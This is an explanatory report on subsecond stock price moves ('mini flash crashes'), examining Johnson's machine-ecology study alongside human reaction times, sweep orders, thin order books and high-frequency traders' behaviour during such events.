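# Machine interactions faster than human response time

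## What is a machine ecology, and how fast is too fast for a person?

A machine ecology is a population of automated systems that share or compete for resources and react to one another's actions. Trading programs on stock exchanges are the best-documented example. Other examples may include attack and defence software on computer networks, power grid controllers and programs built on language models. Many of these systems respond to one another faster than a person can notice that anything has happened.

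The claim that such speed changes how markets behave comes from the physicist Neil Johnson's group at the University of Miami. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) collected 18,520 sudden price moves and argued that the change happens below about one second. People and machines trade together at longer timescales (a mixed regime), but only machines can take part at shorter ones (a machine-only regime). They defined an ultrafast extreme event, or mini flash crash, as a price move of more than 0.8% in one direction, over at least ten price changes, within 1.5 seconds.

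In one such move, on 7 October 2008, shares in the investment bank Goldman Sachs fell by $1.89, or 1.6%, on the New York Stock Exchange in less than 400 milliseconds (thousandths of a second), then immediately returned to their earlier price. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, counted 58 trades during the drop, roughly one every seven milliseconds, totalling 86,000 shares. The 5,140 events they examined lasted 413 milliseconds on average, so this one was not unusually quick.

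### Orders, quotes and liquidity

An exchange keeps an order book for each stock, which lists the standing offers to buy and sell at each price. A trader willing to wait adds an offer to the list. A trader who wants to trade immediately sends a market order, and the exchange matches it with the best offers on the other side, working down the list until the order is complete. The best quotes are the highest price any buyer currently offers and the lowest any seller will accept. The gap between them is the spread.

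Suppose buyers have offered to take 1,000 shares at $118.00, another 1,000 at $117.90 and another 1,000 at $117.50. A market order to sell 500 shares doesn't change the price. An order to sell 2,500 uses up the first two offers and part of the third, so the last shares sell for 0.4% less than the first, although nobody has changed their opinion of the company. Liquidity is how much traders can buy or sell at once without moving the price far. It can disappear quickly because traders can cancel their standing offers.

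Much of it comes from market makers, who quote both buying and selling prices and earn the spread between them. Many are now high-frequency traders, which are automated, hold positions briefly and depend on very low latency (the delay between an event and a system's response to it).

A feedback loop arises when the result of an action prompts more of the same action. For example, a program might buy whenever the order book holds more offers to buy than to sell. Each purchase removes an offer to sell, and the larger imbalance further prompts other programs with the same rule to buy. The loop normally limits itself because quoting on both sides becomes more profitable as the spread widens, so market makers refill the book. If the market makers have withdrawn, nothing in the loop stops it.

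### Where the ecological comparison comes from

The comparison between trading programs and species comes from J. Doyne Farmer of the Santa Fe Institute and Spyros Skouras of the Athens University of Economics and Business, in Foresight's *An ecological perspective on the future of computer trading*, an August 2011 review for a UK government project. Trading software follows fixed rules, so each program does a narrow job, and a market contains many kinds of specialized programs. Their equivalent of food is inefficiency, which here means any pattern in prices regular enough to trade on.

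The comparison has a precise form, which Farmer had published in 2002. Let r(A) be the average return of trading activity A, and x(B) the amount of capital behind activity B. The gain of A due to B is

g(A, B) = ∂r(A) / ∂x(B),

or how much A's return changes as B grows. When g(A, B) and g(B, A) are both negative, the two activities compete. When both are positive they are symbiotic. If A gains from more of B while B loses from more of A, then A is a predator and B its prey. Together these numbers make up a financial food web, a map of who profits from whom.

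Mutual funds are prey in this sense. A fund that keeps fixed proportions of different shares has to sell those that have risen and buy those that have fallen, which predictably pushes prices back. Pairs traders watch shares that usually move together and trade before the funds do, buying the one that has dropped and betting against the one that has climbed. Pairs traders earn higher returns when funds rebalance more, but additional pairs trading lowers the funds' returns.

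Programs also settle into niches that nobody designed for them. In 2011 the London Stock Exchange ended its day with an auction at a random moment between 16:35:00 and 16:35:30, and it published the likely closing price as orders came in. A program gained an advantage by placing its order last, as long as it did not miss the auction. In the data that Farmer and Skouras present, the indicated price changed for more than 50 of the 424 most heavily traded shares during 16:34:59, the last second in which an order was certain to count. A smaller burst of changes came at 16:35:01, presumably from programs whose owners accepted the risk of being too late.

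Strategies also have a life cycle. One pairs-trading signal's correlation with later price movements fell from about 15% in 1975 to about 5% by 1998, as traders put more money into it. By 2007, thousands of funds were trading in similar ways. When several large firms sold their holdings that August to raise cash, others with the same positions lost money and sold too, and many funds closed. This is an example of crowding, in which many agents follow the same strategy at once and their actions add up instead of cancelling.

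Adaptation, however, is far slower than trading. Farmer and Skouras estimate its pace from the Sharpe ratio S, a strategy's expected yearly return divided by the standard deviation of that return. After t years of data, confidence that the strategy works is S√t standard deviations. The usual 95% confidence requires about two standard deviations, which takes 4/S² years to reach. They double this to 8/S² because investors also want to see a live trial. A good ordinary strategy, with S = 1, therefore lasts about eight years before rivals begin to reduce its profits. The same formula gives about a month for a ratio near 10, which they quote for one high-speed market maker.

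A month is still millions of times longer than the 400-millisecond Goldman Sachs drop. The programs that interacted during the drop could compete and prey on one another, but their population had no time to evolve. It evolves between events, largely through people who rewrite software and move capital. The ecological comparison is strongest for this slow evolution, and applying it to the fast interactions within an event requires a separate argument.

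It is also unclear whether variety makes a market safer. By 2011 biologists had debated the equivalent question about ecosystems for at least half a century. Many expected diverse ecosystems to withstand shocks better, but in 1972 Robert May showed that randomly assembled model ecosystems became less stable as they grew more diverse. Based on market simulations, Farmer and Skouras lean towards the view that diversity helps, but they concede that there was little real evidence either way because researchers could seldom see who had placed which order. Even a population of specialists may behave alike. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) reports that high-frequency programs mostly react in similar ways to the same public information, so their strategies are less diverse than those of human traders and their actions are more correlated.

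Skouras still takes the ecological view. In London School of Economics' *What have we learnt about financial ecology, market speed & auctions* (2023), slides that look back on the Foresight work, he distinguishes absolute speed from relative speed. He argues that making everyone faster no longer improves markets, but that being faster than a rival is worth even more to a trader than people appreciate. This would explain the spending on speed around 2012, when one company was laying a $300 million transatlantic cable to save five milliseconds and a new chip could prepare a trade in 740 nanoseconds, less than a millionth of a second.

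Johnson's group applied the ecological idea to the subsecond range and hoped to extend it further. In *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), the University of Miami's announcement of the group's paper that year, Johnson calls programs that fall into the same behaviour a "cyber mob" and suggests the model could help with cyber-attacks and cyber-warfare.

### How long a person takes

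Human response time varies with the task and is shortest in tests with one signal and one button. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, tested 1,469 adults in New Zealand, who pressed a mouse button as soon as a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. They took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after correction for screen and mouse delays. The researchers measured the time needed for the finger movement separately and subtracted it, and estimated that detection alone took about 131 milliseconds. Other large studies report averages from 233 to nearly 400 milliseconds, and slow equipment may account for part of the difference.

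Having to choose between responses more than doubles the reaction time. In *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015), largely the same people pressed one button for a blue P and another for an orange P or an F of either colour. They took 550 milliseconds on average and pressed the wrong button 6.5% of the time. The youngest group averaged 472 milliseconds and the oldest 590. Averages in comparable studies range from 475 to 801 milliseconds.

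Visual clutter slows people further. *Ageing modulates the effects of scene complexity on visual search* reports an experiment with virtual scenes that timed how long people took to select a target once their eyes were on it. Young adults took 0.84 seconds in a moderately complex scene and 0.97 seconds in a highly complex one. Older adults took 1.29 and 1.61 seconds.

Johnson and colleagues rely on two other figures. The first is 650 milliseconds, which they give as the time a chess grandmaster needs to realise that her king is in checkmate, before she makes any physical response. The figure probably comes from an experiment that Pertti Saariluoma published in 1984, which would be weak evidence for it. According to *Checking Chess Checks with Chunks* (Smith, Gobet and Lane, 2009), participants saw a white king and a single black piece on the board and had to decide whether the king was in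 check. That is much easier to judge than checkmate. Only one of the eight participants was a grandmaster, who took about a third as long as the beginners. Smith and colleagues' computer model of the task allows 200 milliseconds for the initial reaction and the button press, so the measured times evidently included the physical response that Johnson's group excludes.

The second figure is one second, which Johnson and colleagues call the quickest that someone can notice such a cue and physically react "in many areas of human activity". As a minimum, this is wrong for simple reactions, which take about a quarter of a second. Elsewhere in the paper they describe one second as typical for a person who is neither highly trained nor fully attentive, such as an ordinary motorist, which is easier to defend. It is a reasonable round number for how long a person takes to notice something unexpected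 on a busy screen and respond sensibly, but it is not a biological limit below which people can no longer take part in a market.

A trader probably could not have intervened in time while Goldman Sachs's share price was falling. The fall lasted long enough for a simple reaction, such as pressing a button to cancel all orders with a finger already on it, but the trader would first have had to recognise the problem. The 58 trades moved the price by about three cents each on average, so the first few would have looked like ordinary selling, and much of the fall was over by the time it stood out. Deciding whether to act would then have taken half a second or more. People who must take over a task from an automated system generally need longer still.

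The table compares these human times with machine times. The entries for networks, grids and language models are typical values, because their speeds vary with the equipment. Language models produce text in units called tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word.

| Timescale | Market | Network | Power grid | Language model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microseconds | Singapore Exchange's system answers an order: under 90 | Light travels 1 km through optical fibre: 5 | A transistor in an inverter switches on and off: tens to hundreds | A chip completes one small step of the model's arithmetic: a few | No response possible |
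| Tens of milliseconds | The two example events that Johnson's group plots: 25 each | A signal crosses the Atlantic and returns: just under 60 | One cycle of 50-hertz alternating current: 20 | One token, at 50 tokens a second: 20 | No response possible |
| Tenths of a second | Goldman Sachs drop: under 0.4 | A signal goes up to a geostationary satellite and back, both ways: about 0.5 | Protective equipment disconnects a faulty line: about 0.1 | First token of a short reply: a few tenths | Simple reaction: 0.23; two-way choice: 0.55 |
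| Seconds | Shares in BATS, an exchange operator, lose almost all their value: 1.5 | A computer waits before resending an unanswered connection request: about 1 | Generators begin to raise output after a power station fails: a few | A 200-token answer, at 50 tokens a second: 4 | Selecting a target in a complex scene: 0.8 to 1.6 |
| Minutes | US share index falls 900 points on 6 May 2010: under 5 | Routers settle on new paths after a major failure: up to several | Operators bring reserve power stations into use: about 10 | An agent works through dozens of steps with software tools: several | Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault: several or more |

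### Event, detection and correction

Whether a process is "too fast" for people depends on which of three durations one measures. The event's length runs from the first abnormal action to the last. Detection time runs until someone who could act on the event recognises it. Correction time runs until the event's effects are undone, or until someone has changed whatever allowed it. Johnson's thresholds of 650 milliseconds and one second apply only to the event's length.

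In the Goldman Sachs case, correction came two years before public detection, the reverse of the expected order. The event took less than 400 milliseconds and the price corrected itself at once. Golub and colleagues write that the general public learned of mini flash crashes only in late 2010, when the data company Nanex went through market records after the much larger crash of that May. The rebound did not by itself repay anyone who had sold on the way down, though the sums were small. If all 86,000 shares had been sold at the lowest price, the sellers would have lost about $163,000 in total.

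When BATS shares began trading on 23 March 2012, their price fell from $15.25 to $0.0002 within 1.5 seconds. That was too fast for people to intervene, but nobody could have overlooked the fall, and there was still time to correct it. The company withdrew the shares later the same day. The crash of 6 May 2010 was slow enough for people to watch as it happened. The Dow Jones index lost 900 points in under five minutes, then took another 15 minutes to regain most of its losses.

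Detection also depends on the time resolution of the data. Farmer and Skouras compared prices for 13 large companies on the London Stock Exchange and on Chi-X, a rival trading venue, during May 2009. Neither market led the other on most days when prices were sampled once a minute, but London led clearly when they were sampled three times a second, with 60 to 80% of the influence on price by a standard measure. Until shortly before their review, London's own published data had time stamps no finer than one second.

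## What did the first study of subsecond price moves find?

Johnson's group used much finer records than London's one-second time stamps. The data came from Nanex, which had stored the stream of prices that exchanges send to professional traders, and ran from 3 January 2006 to 3 February 2011. Nanex's founder, Eric Hunsader, co-wrote the paper. *Brave new world*, a companion review by Johnson and Zhao for the Foresight project, lists the exchanges covered, including New York, Nasdaq, the American Stock Exchange, Boston and Chicago, as well as two outside the United States, in Winnipeg and London.

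Nanex searched the stream for moves of more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds. Each move had to include at least ten consecutive price changes in the same direction, down for a crash or up for a spike. The price didn't have to recover, although the name "mini flash crash" suggests that it does. In *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (2018), Braun, Fiegen and colleagues applied nearly the same test to large US companies in the S&P 500 index for 2007 and 2008. After 30 trades, about 30% of the events had reversed by less than a fifth.

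The criterion is a rule of thumb, and some obvious cases fail it. *Mini Flash Crashes* (Laly and Petitjean, 2019) mentions a security that lost 6.5% and recovered in just under four seconds, too slow to count. In practice the time limit matters little. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) reports less than 12% more events when the limit is extended to two seconds. The 0.8% threshold matters more because most events are not far above it. Braun and colleagues found an average crash of 1.4% and an average spike of 1.5%, and fewer than 2% of either exceeded 5%.

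### The 18,520 events

In their 2012 preprint, Johnson and colleagues described the total as "more than one per trading day", while Johnson and Zhao put it at about ten a day. Both figures are too low, because the period contained about 1,280 trading days, which makes the average just over 14 a day. Spread across the several thousand companies in the market, that is less than one event per company per year.

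Crashes and spikes were about equally common. The study inferred from this that the events did not result from a rule aimed at falling prices, such as the uptick rule, which restricted short selling (selling borrowed shares) while a price was dropping. The inference is sound but rules out very little. US regulators had abolished the uptick rule in July 2007, and the order-routing rules that Golub and colleagues blame for most of these events work the same way whether prices rise or fall.

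Short events greatly outnumbered long ones, with about ten times as many lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds as 900 to 1,000. Johnson and Zhao give rough counts of 3,000 events under 100 milliseconds and 2,000 between 100 and 200, which look too low for a total of 18,520 and may cover only crashes or only spikes. Some decline with duration would be expected whoever is trading, because a run ends at the first tick in the opposite direction and a longer run has more chances to meet one. The study's stronger evidence for a change near one second comes from testing the sizes of the events against a power law.

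The preprint plots two exceptionally large events. Shares in Ambac, a bond insurer, fell by 14% on 4 November 2009 in 20 downward ticks, and shares in the computer maker Super Micro rose by 26% on 1 October 2010 in 31 upward ticks. Ambac's shares cost only about $1.57, so they fell by 22 cents, or roughly a cent per tick. Both events were recorded as lasting 25 milliseconds. The preprint describes the data as having millisecond resolution, but Golub and colleagues, whose 5,140 events evidently come from the same list, give the precision of the time stamps as 25 milliseconds. Each event would then have lasted a single step of the clock, and its true duration is uncertain by about 25 milliseconds.

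### From preprint to published paper

*Scientific Reports* published the study in September 2013 as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*. The published version covered the same 18,520 events but called them "ultrafast extreme events" instead of "black swans", a popular term for rare and unforeseen shocks.

According to a passage from the study that Laly and Petitjean quote, crashes and spikes are typically more than 30 standard deviations larger than the average price movement on either side, so chance should have produced essentially none. That conclusion holds only if price movements roughly follow a normal distribution. Share prices make very large moves far more often than a normal distribution predicts, as Johnson and Zhao explain in their own review.

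The published paper also argues that the events were too fast, and reversed too quickly, to be reactions to news. But Braun and colleagues found that many of them did not reverse quickly. At least one cluster they recorded also looks like a reaction to news: eight crashes within one second, at 10:35:01 on 10 December 2008, in the shares of six energy companies. That day was a Wednesday, and the US government publishes its weekly oil inventory figures at about that time on Wednesday mornings. Programs can read a published number and trade on it in far less than a second.

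### The link to the 2008 crisis

Both versions report that the ten stocks with the most events all belonged to financial institutions, and that the number of events rose steeply in late 2008 as the market fell during the financial crisis. In an interview with Vice, Johnson named Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, J. P. Morgan, Bank of America and Lehman Brothers among the worst affected. Braun and colleagues found the same pattern in a different dataset. Financial companies averaged 33 events each over two years, and Morgan Stanley had 717. Energy companies averaged 14, and makers of consumer staples averaged 3.

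Johnson and colleagues compared the events to tiny cracks in an aircraft's fuselage, which can appear before or as a piece breaks off. They suggested that instability below one second was coupled to instability over months and years, and warned that rules aimed at one timescale could cause dangerous feedback at the other. Johnson went further in the interview, saying that trading programs had detected the weakness of financial companies about a year before the crash, though he was "not necessarily saying they caused it".

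A simpler explanation is that the crisis made prices swing more widely, and a fixed threshold catches more events when they do. Let σ be a stock's volatility, the standard deviation of its ordinary price movements, and suppose that the chance of a move larger than x is proportional to

(σ / x)³.

An exponent of about three is a common estimate for share prices over longer intervals and is only a rough guide here. With x fixed at 0.8%, the expected number of events grows as σ³, so doubling the volatility gives eight times as many events and tripling it gives 27 times as many.

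Golub and colleagues report 1,058 events in September 2008, 2,919 in October, 672 in November and 491 in May 2010. These four months accounted for 27.75% of all the events listed, so the other months must have averaged about 235 each, and October 2008 had roughly 12 times that number. The VIX, an index of expected volatility in US shares, averaged about 60 that October, nearly three times its August level. Volatility that high could have produced the whole surge without any change in how trading programs interacted.

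But volatility cannot be the only cause, because the VIX was just as high in November, when the number of events fell by three quarters. Johnson and Zhao plotted the monthly counts against market volatility and found that the two generally rose together, but that "one is not simply a mirror of the other".

Heavy trading and low share prices are other ordinary reasons a stock might have more extreme events. An event needs at least ten ticks within 1.5 seconds, so heavily traded shares have more chances to produce one. US exchanges quote most shares in whole cents, so ten ticks come to at least ten cents, which exceeds the 0.8% threshold at any price below $12.50. Morgan Stanley's shares cost about $50 at the start of 2008 and closed below $10 on 10 October. While the price stayed below $12.50, any run of ten ticks within 1.5 seconds counted as an extreme event.

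Gaps in the order book probably explain some of the difference between companies. Goldman Sachs had 124 events in 2008 and Apple had nine, although both stocks lost more than half their value that year. Braun and colleagues compared typical order books for the two and found that Goldman's had many empty price levels, while Apple's was densely filled. A large order therefore moved Goldman's price further.

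One way to remove the effect of volatility is to let the threshold move with it. Calcagnile, Bormetti and colleagues (2015), in *Collective synchronization and high frequency systemic instabilities in financial markets*, counted a jump whenever

|r| / σ > 4,

where r is a stock's return over one minute and σ its current volatility. They followed 140 heavily traded US stocks a year from 2001 to 2013, the years in which automated trading took over, and the total number of jumps went down. Minutes in which many stocks jumped together became up to ten times more frequent, so they did find a growing instability, but of another kind. Their one-minute returns cannot settle what happens below one second. The direct test would be to rescale the 0.8% threshold for each stock and month in the Nanex data and see whether the banks still stand out.

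The timing doesn't support the fuselage comparison either. Cracks are a useful warning only if they appear before the break. In Braun and colleagues' weekly counts, events surged in September and October 2008, around and after the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers on 15 September. Johnson told Vice that the events had been escalating for up to a year and a half before the crash, but bank shares had also been unusually volatile since the credit markets seized up in August 2007. To be a useful warning, an early rise in events would have to predict trouble better than volatility already did, which Johnson and colleagues did not test.

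There is also no obvious way for the damage to spread. A crack weakens the metal around it, but a price drop that lasts half a second does not reduce a bank's capital. The banks of 2008 failed because they had lost money on mortgages and their lenders withdrew. Golub and colleagues did find a lasting effect on trading: the spread between the best quotes on any exchange widened from 0.24% to 0.58% in the minute after an event. This made trading more expensive during that minute, but it does not explain how Lehman Brothers became insolvent. In October 2008, when the market was falling fast, the list has 1,709 spikes and only 1,210 crashes. Wide swings in both directions would explain that more easily than accumulating damage.

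Similar clusters have since appeared without a banking crisis. Henrichs and colleagues searched 100 heavily traded US stocks and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. They counted 492 on 28 January 2021 alone, 444 of them in American Airlines, during a short squeeze, when traders who had bet against a share rush to buy it back as the price rises. Even 2014, a calm year, had nearly six events per stock under their two-second limit, about the same yearly rate as Braun and colleagues found for 2007 and 2008. The comparison is rough because the stocks differ and Henrichs and colleagues included trading before and after normal hours, but it gives no evidence that frequent events predict a crisis.

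The events did correlate with the crisis, and bank shares had the most of them. But volatility, heavy trading, low share prices and thin order books would together produce much the same pattern, and Johnson and colleagues did not separate these factors from the effect they proposed.

### What prices can show without names

A price record gives the time, size, price and exchange of every trade. Researchers can use it to establish that subsecond price moves happen, how long they last and which stocks they affect. But the record does not identify the traders, and most of what is interesting about a machine ecology depends on who they are.

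The 58 trades in the Goldman Sachs drop could have come from dozens of programs reacting to one another, or equally from one large order that the exchange matched against a series of standing offers. The record would look much the same in either case. Speed doesn't establish whether machines were responsible either, because a person could have placed the order that started a 25-millisecond crash, even though nobody could have intervened during it.

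Johnson told Quartz that he could not tell whether the events were "18,000 lucky breaks for one of the algorithms" or a new form of insider trading. The preprint also says that choosing between explanations may require data on who traded, along with details of each exchange at the millisecond scale. Johnson and his coauthors proposed that many programs crowd into the same strategy at once. They based this on a model that can reproduce such price moves, but they had no record of programs actually doing it.

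Regulators and some academics have since obtained records that identify types of trader. The FCA, the UK's financial regulator, used such records to study mini flash crashes in the shares of 350 large British companies between January 2014 and June 2015. On average, firms that mainly trade for clients appeared to drive the price moves, although these firms may use technology similar to that of high-frequency traders. Even with such records, which traders appear to drive the moves can depend on how researchers identify the events. Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025), in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, compared Nanex's criterion with two other methods and concluded that the choice of method was critical.

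## What causes price moves that last less than a second?

Researchers disagree about whether these price moves come from a chain reaction among many programs, as Johnson's group proposed, or from a single order too large for the offers waiting on an exchange. A person could send such an order, and it could move the price without other programs responding.

A chain reaction between programs and a single order should leave different patterns in trading records. In a chain reaction, each program has to receive the new price before sending its own order. Golub and colleagues cite an estimate that the fastest traders on Nasdaq respond to a changed quote in two to three milliseconds, so a chain reaction should consist of many small steps at least that far apart, from several traders. The trades from a single order should come almost at once. Public records don't name the traders, but they include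 the best quotes and, in the United States, a code for certain types of order.

### How a sweep order runs through one exchange

US shares trade on many exchanges, each with its own order book. During the years that Golub and colleagues studied, a federal regulation called Regulation NMS connected these exchanges through its Order Protection Rule. An exchange could not complete a trade at a worse price than the best quote on another exchange. It normally had to send part of the order to the exchange with the better price first, which took time.

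Traders could avoid this delay with an intermarket sweep order. By marking an order as a sweep, a trader took over the exchange's duty to respect the best quotes elsewhere. The trader had to simultaneously send orders to all the exchanges showing those quotes, each large enough to take the shares displayed at the best price. The exchange that received the main order could then fill it immediately without checking other markets.

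Suppose a trader wants to sell 6,000 shares, and the best bid is $50.00 on both exchange A and exchange B. On A, buyers want 500 shares at $50.00 and another 500 at each five-cent step below that. On B, they want 500 shares at $50.00 and 6,000 at $49.99. The trader sends a sweep order for 500 shares to B, which satisfies the rule, and one for 5,500 shares to A. The order on A fills at 11 prices, from $50.00 down to $49.50. That is a 1% fall in ten steps, enough to count as an ultrafast extreme event.

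The buyers on B who would have paid $49.99 buy nothing, because the rule protected only the best price on each exchange, the "top of the book", and their bid was one cent below it. The trader receives about $1,325 less than if most of the order had gone to B. A trader might accept such a loss for speed, or might not have known how thin A's book was. But sweep orders carry a limit price, so the sender has agreed in advance to any price down to that limit.

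Golub and colleagues attributed 3,488 of their 5,140 events, or 67.85%, to sweep orders. They required every trade in such an event to carry the sweep code, except any opening trades at ordinary prices. The average event involved 19 trades and about 14,350 shares, and 59% of the events occurred on the New York Stock Exchange. In the Goldman Sachs drop, 57 of the 58 trades carried the code. The collapse of BATS shares on their first day of trading was also a series of sweep orders, executed on Nasdaq.

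They attributed another 238 events, or 4.64%, to automatic routing. In these cases, a trader sends an ordinary order to an exchange that is not showing the best price. The exchange forwards only enough of the order to take the best quotes elsewhere, then fills the rest from its own book, even if other exchanges have better prices at the next level down. The other 1,414 events, or 27.51%, fitted neither definition. Many of these presumably mixed sweep trades with ordinary ones, which would suggest more than one order.

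Golub and colleagues conclude that regulation and the division of trading among many exchanges caused most of the events. The rule is better described as failing to prevent them, because without it a trader could still send a large order to one exchange and ignore the rest. Golub and colleagues considered a rule protecting every price in every book, but thought it would be extremely costly and complex. Offers deep in a book might also disappear before an order could reach them. The researchers preferred that regulators act against traders who misuse sweep orders, and consider banning the orders altogether.

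They also suspect high-frequency traders of sending most of the sweep orders, because only brokers and clients with direct access through a broker could use them. This is weak evidence because brokers also trade on behalf of ordinary investors. A pension fund's sale could reach the market as a sweep order without anyone at the fund having chosen that order type.

A more serious problem is that the sweep code identifies a type of order, and several traders can use the same type within a second. The average event had 19 trades in 413 milliseconds, or about one every 23 milliseconds. An exchange normally matches a single order in one operation, so the resulting trades should be much closer together. Delays in the exchange's systems or the public data feed might have spread them out, but some of the longer events probably contained several successive sweep orders. These could have come from one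 trader splitting up a large sale, or from several programs reacting to the falling price. A fast program had time to respond to each trade before the next one. The 67.85% is therefore the share of events in which traders used sweep orders, and an unknown number of those events may still have been chain reactions.

### Large jumps in the best quotes

Braun and colleagues found 5,529 crashes and spikes in 2007 and 2008, and measured the largest single jump in the best bid during each crash and in the best offer during each spike. The largest jump was at least 0.5% in 57% of the crashes and 60% of the spikes. In 40% of the crashes and 45% of the spikes, a single jump was large enough to meet the 0.8% threshold. This is evidence against many small orders having moved the price, because they should have changed the quote in small steps.

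They attribute each of these jumps to a large market order, but they define a large order by how far it moves the quote, regardless of the number of shares, so the word "large" makes the orders sound more substantial than they were. If the best bid is for 100 shares at $50.00 and the next is at $49.60, a sale of 100 shares lowers the best bid by 0.8%. If the buyer at $50.00 canceled instead, the best bid would fall by the same amount without a trade.

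Another weakness, which Braun and colleagues acknowledge, is that the dataset's time stamps were precise only to one second. They knew the order of the trades within each second but not the spacing, so they placed the trades at equal intervals and widened the time limit for an event from 1.5 to two seconds. They could count the steps in a price move but could not tell whether 20 milliseconds or half a second separated them. They recommend repeating the analysis with millisecond data.

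Henrichs and colleagues, from the same research group, studied 100 heavily traded stocks in each of two later years, using records with millisecond time stamps for 2014 and nanosecond time stamps for 2021. Across all the years, including 2007 and 2008, 40% to 62% of events contained a quote jump of more than 0.5%. The pattern therefore did not result from the coarse time stamps in the first study, and it persisted despite large changes in who was trading and how fast.

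Henrichs and colleagues added up the shares traded from the start of each event until the price had moved 0.8%. Events with larger quote jumps tended to have smaller volumes, the opposite of what we would expect if huge orders were responsible. The results fit an ordinary order reaching a gap in the order book better than they fit an enormous order using up the orders in a full one.

### Why the book is thin

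The spread gives some warning of these gaps. Henrichs and colleagues calculated it as

s = (a − b) / a,

where a is the best offer and b the best bid. Averaged over all events, the spread was already widening before the price move began. Even a stock that is usually easy to trade can have a moment when few offers stand near the current price. Differences between stocks point the same way. *Cross-Section of Mini Flash Crashes and Their Detection by a State-Space Approach* reports that larger companies and more liquid shares were consistently more resistant to such events.

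Most of the events in 2014 and 2021 came just after regular trading began at 9:30 a.m. or just after it ended at 4 p.m. Traders are still building up their offers just after the open and are withdrawing them just after the close. The Order Protection Rule applies only during regular hours, so it cannot have contributed to the events after 4 p.m.

Henrichs and colleagues suggest that many events may result from brief shortages of liquidity, when cancelled offers leave a gap in the order book and a market order then trades across it. They do not rule out other mechanisms, but they argue that the events happen mainly when trading is light, which gives programs little opportunity to react to one another and amplify the move. That is hard to reconcile with the cluster after 9:30, one of the busiest times of the day. It also does not fit the short squeeze in American Airlines on 28 January 2021,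 which produced 30% of that year's events. A short squeeze is a feedback loop that runs over hours or days and includes people, but many of the individual jumps that day may have come from programs responding to the same rise.

A market maker may cancel an offer because another program has just traded or cancelled, in which case the gap itself results from machines reacting to machines. The two explanations then describe successive parts of one process. The best quotes alone don't show how often this happens, because if programs cancel their bids at the second, third and fourth prices, the best bid stays where it was and the gap becomes visible only when the top bid goes. Henrichs and colleagues accept that they would need the full order book to examine this.

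Golub and colleagues found signs of rapid cancellation. In 1,953 of their events, or 38%, no trade during the event took place at the best quotes on the public feed. They infer that traders had cancelled those quotes before the feed could report the change, and they call this "fleeting liquidity". It was more common in short events with few trades and few shares. However, the finding might partly reflect delays in the feed, which combined data from all the exchanges and was slower than the direct connections that fast traders buy.

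One reason for such cancellations is that market makers often post the same offer on several exchanges to improve their chances of trading. When one copy trades, they cancel the others to avoid trading more than once. An investor who sends orders to the exchanges one at a time will then find that the later offers have gone. Investors can respond with sweep orders, which reach every exchange at the same time, but these give market makers a reason to cancel faster. Each side's behavior encourages the other's, even when a particular crash begins with a single order.

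### How prices recover

The behaviour of the price after an event offers another way to compare the explanations. Braun and colleagues measured recovery after n further trades as

η(n) = (S_end − S_n) / (S_end − S_start),

where S_start is the price at the beginning of the event, S_end the price at its extreme, and S_n the price n trades later. A value of 0 means no recovery and 1 means a complete one. Suppose a share falls from $50.00 to $49.50 and the next trade is at $49.90. Then η(1) is 0.8, because the price has regained 40 of the 50 cents. Negative values mean that the price has continued in the same direction.

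About a quarter of the events in 2007 and 2008 had almost completely recovered after a single trade, but fewer than 40% recovered fully within 100 trades. In about 2% of crashes, the price fell further, so the share of recovered crashes declined for roughly the first five trades before it began to rise. Spikes did not show this initial decline.

The immediate recoveries are expected when an order empties the book on one exchange while better prices remain on others, because the next trade can take place near the old price. But large orders in general tend to move prices for a long time, partly because other traders suspect that the sender knows something. A rebound after one trade implies that hardly any traders suspected this.

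Fast traders can help the price recover. Golub and colleagues looked for moments when the highest bid on any exchange was equal to or above the lowest offer on another. When the bid is higher, a program can buy on the cheaper exchange and sell on the more expensive one for a riskless profit, which pushes the two prices together. These overlaps made up 8% of the best quotes in the minute before a sudden price move and 24% immediately afterwards, then fell back to about 8%. Liquidity took longer to return. On the exchange where the move happened, the average spread rose from 0.46% to 1.32% and stayed wide for the full minute they examined.

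The price moves that do not reverse are harder to interpret. Some probably reflect news that justified the new price. Others might be the first part of a larger sale, or the result of programs revising their quotes because the price had moved. Recovery in 2014 and 2021 was broadly similar to that in 2007 and 2008, and was mostly settled within 50 to 100 trades. In 2021, prices recovered less after spikes than after crashes. Henrichs and colleagues suggest that traders in a rising market were willing to keep buying at the higher price.

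### What high-frequency firms do during an event

Researchers can test the chain-reaction explanation more directly when they know who traded. In *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018) used records in which Nasdaq labelled the trades of 26 high-frequency firms. They found that these firms usually traded against extreme price moves, which dampened them, but did the opposite when several stocks moved at once.

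Sokolov's thesis, *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets* (2017), includes the accepted text of the study. The researchers divided trading in 40 large stocks during 2008 and 2009 into ten-second intervals and selected the most extreme 0.1%, or 45,200 intervals. In the average selected interval, high-frequency firms traded 2,296 shares in the direction of the price move by accepting other traders' offers, and 2,539 shares against it through their own standing offers. On balance they traded 243 shares against the move, a small amount compared with either figure.

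That average combines two opposite patterns. When only one stock had an extreme move, the firms traded a net 1,296 shares against it. When two or more stocks had one in the same ten seconds, the firms traded a net 549 shares per stock in the direction of the move. The researchers suggest that positions built up in several stocks at once become risky enough to trigger the firms' risk controls. They estimated that the firms' potential loss over the next ten seconds, if prices moved sharply against them, rose from $936 when one stock was affected to over $5,000 when more than ten were. These sums are tiny for 26 trading firms, but they cover only the positions built up in each interval, in 40 stocks on one exchange.

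Most subsecond events affect a single stock. In the data Braun and colleagues used, only about 9% of the seconds with an event had more than one. If the pattern from the ten-second study also held below one second, high-frequency firms would be trading against the price move in most mini flash crashes. But a share that drops for 400 milliseconds and returns to its earlier price has barely changed by the end of a ten-second interval, so the study would have missed the Goldman Sachs drop. That study's researchers also examined the moves second by second and did not see the firms switch to amplifying them, but they could not rule out a switch lasting a few milliseconds.

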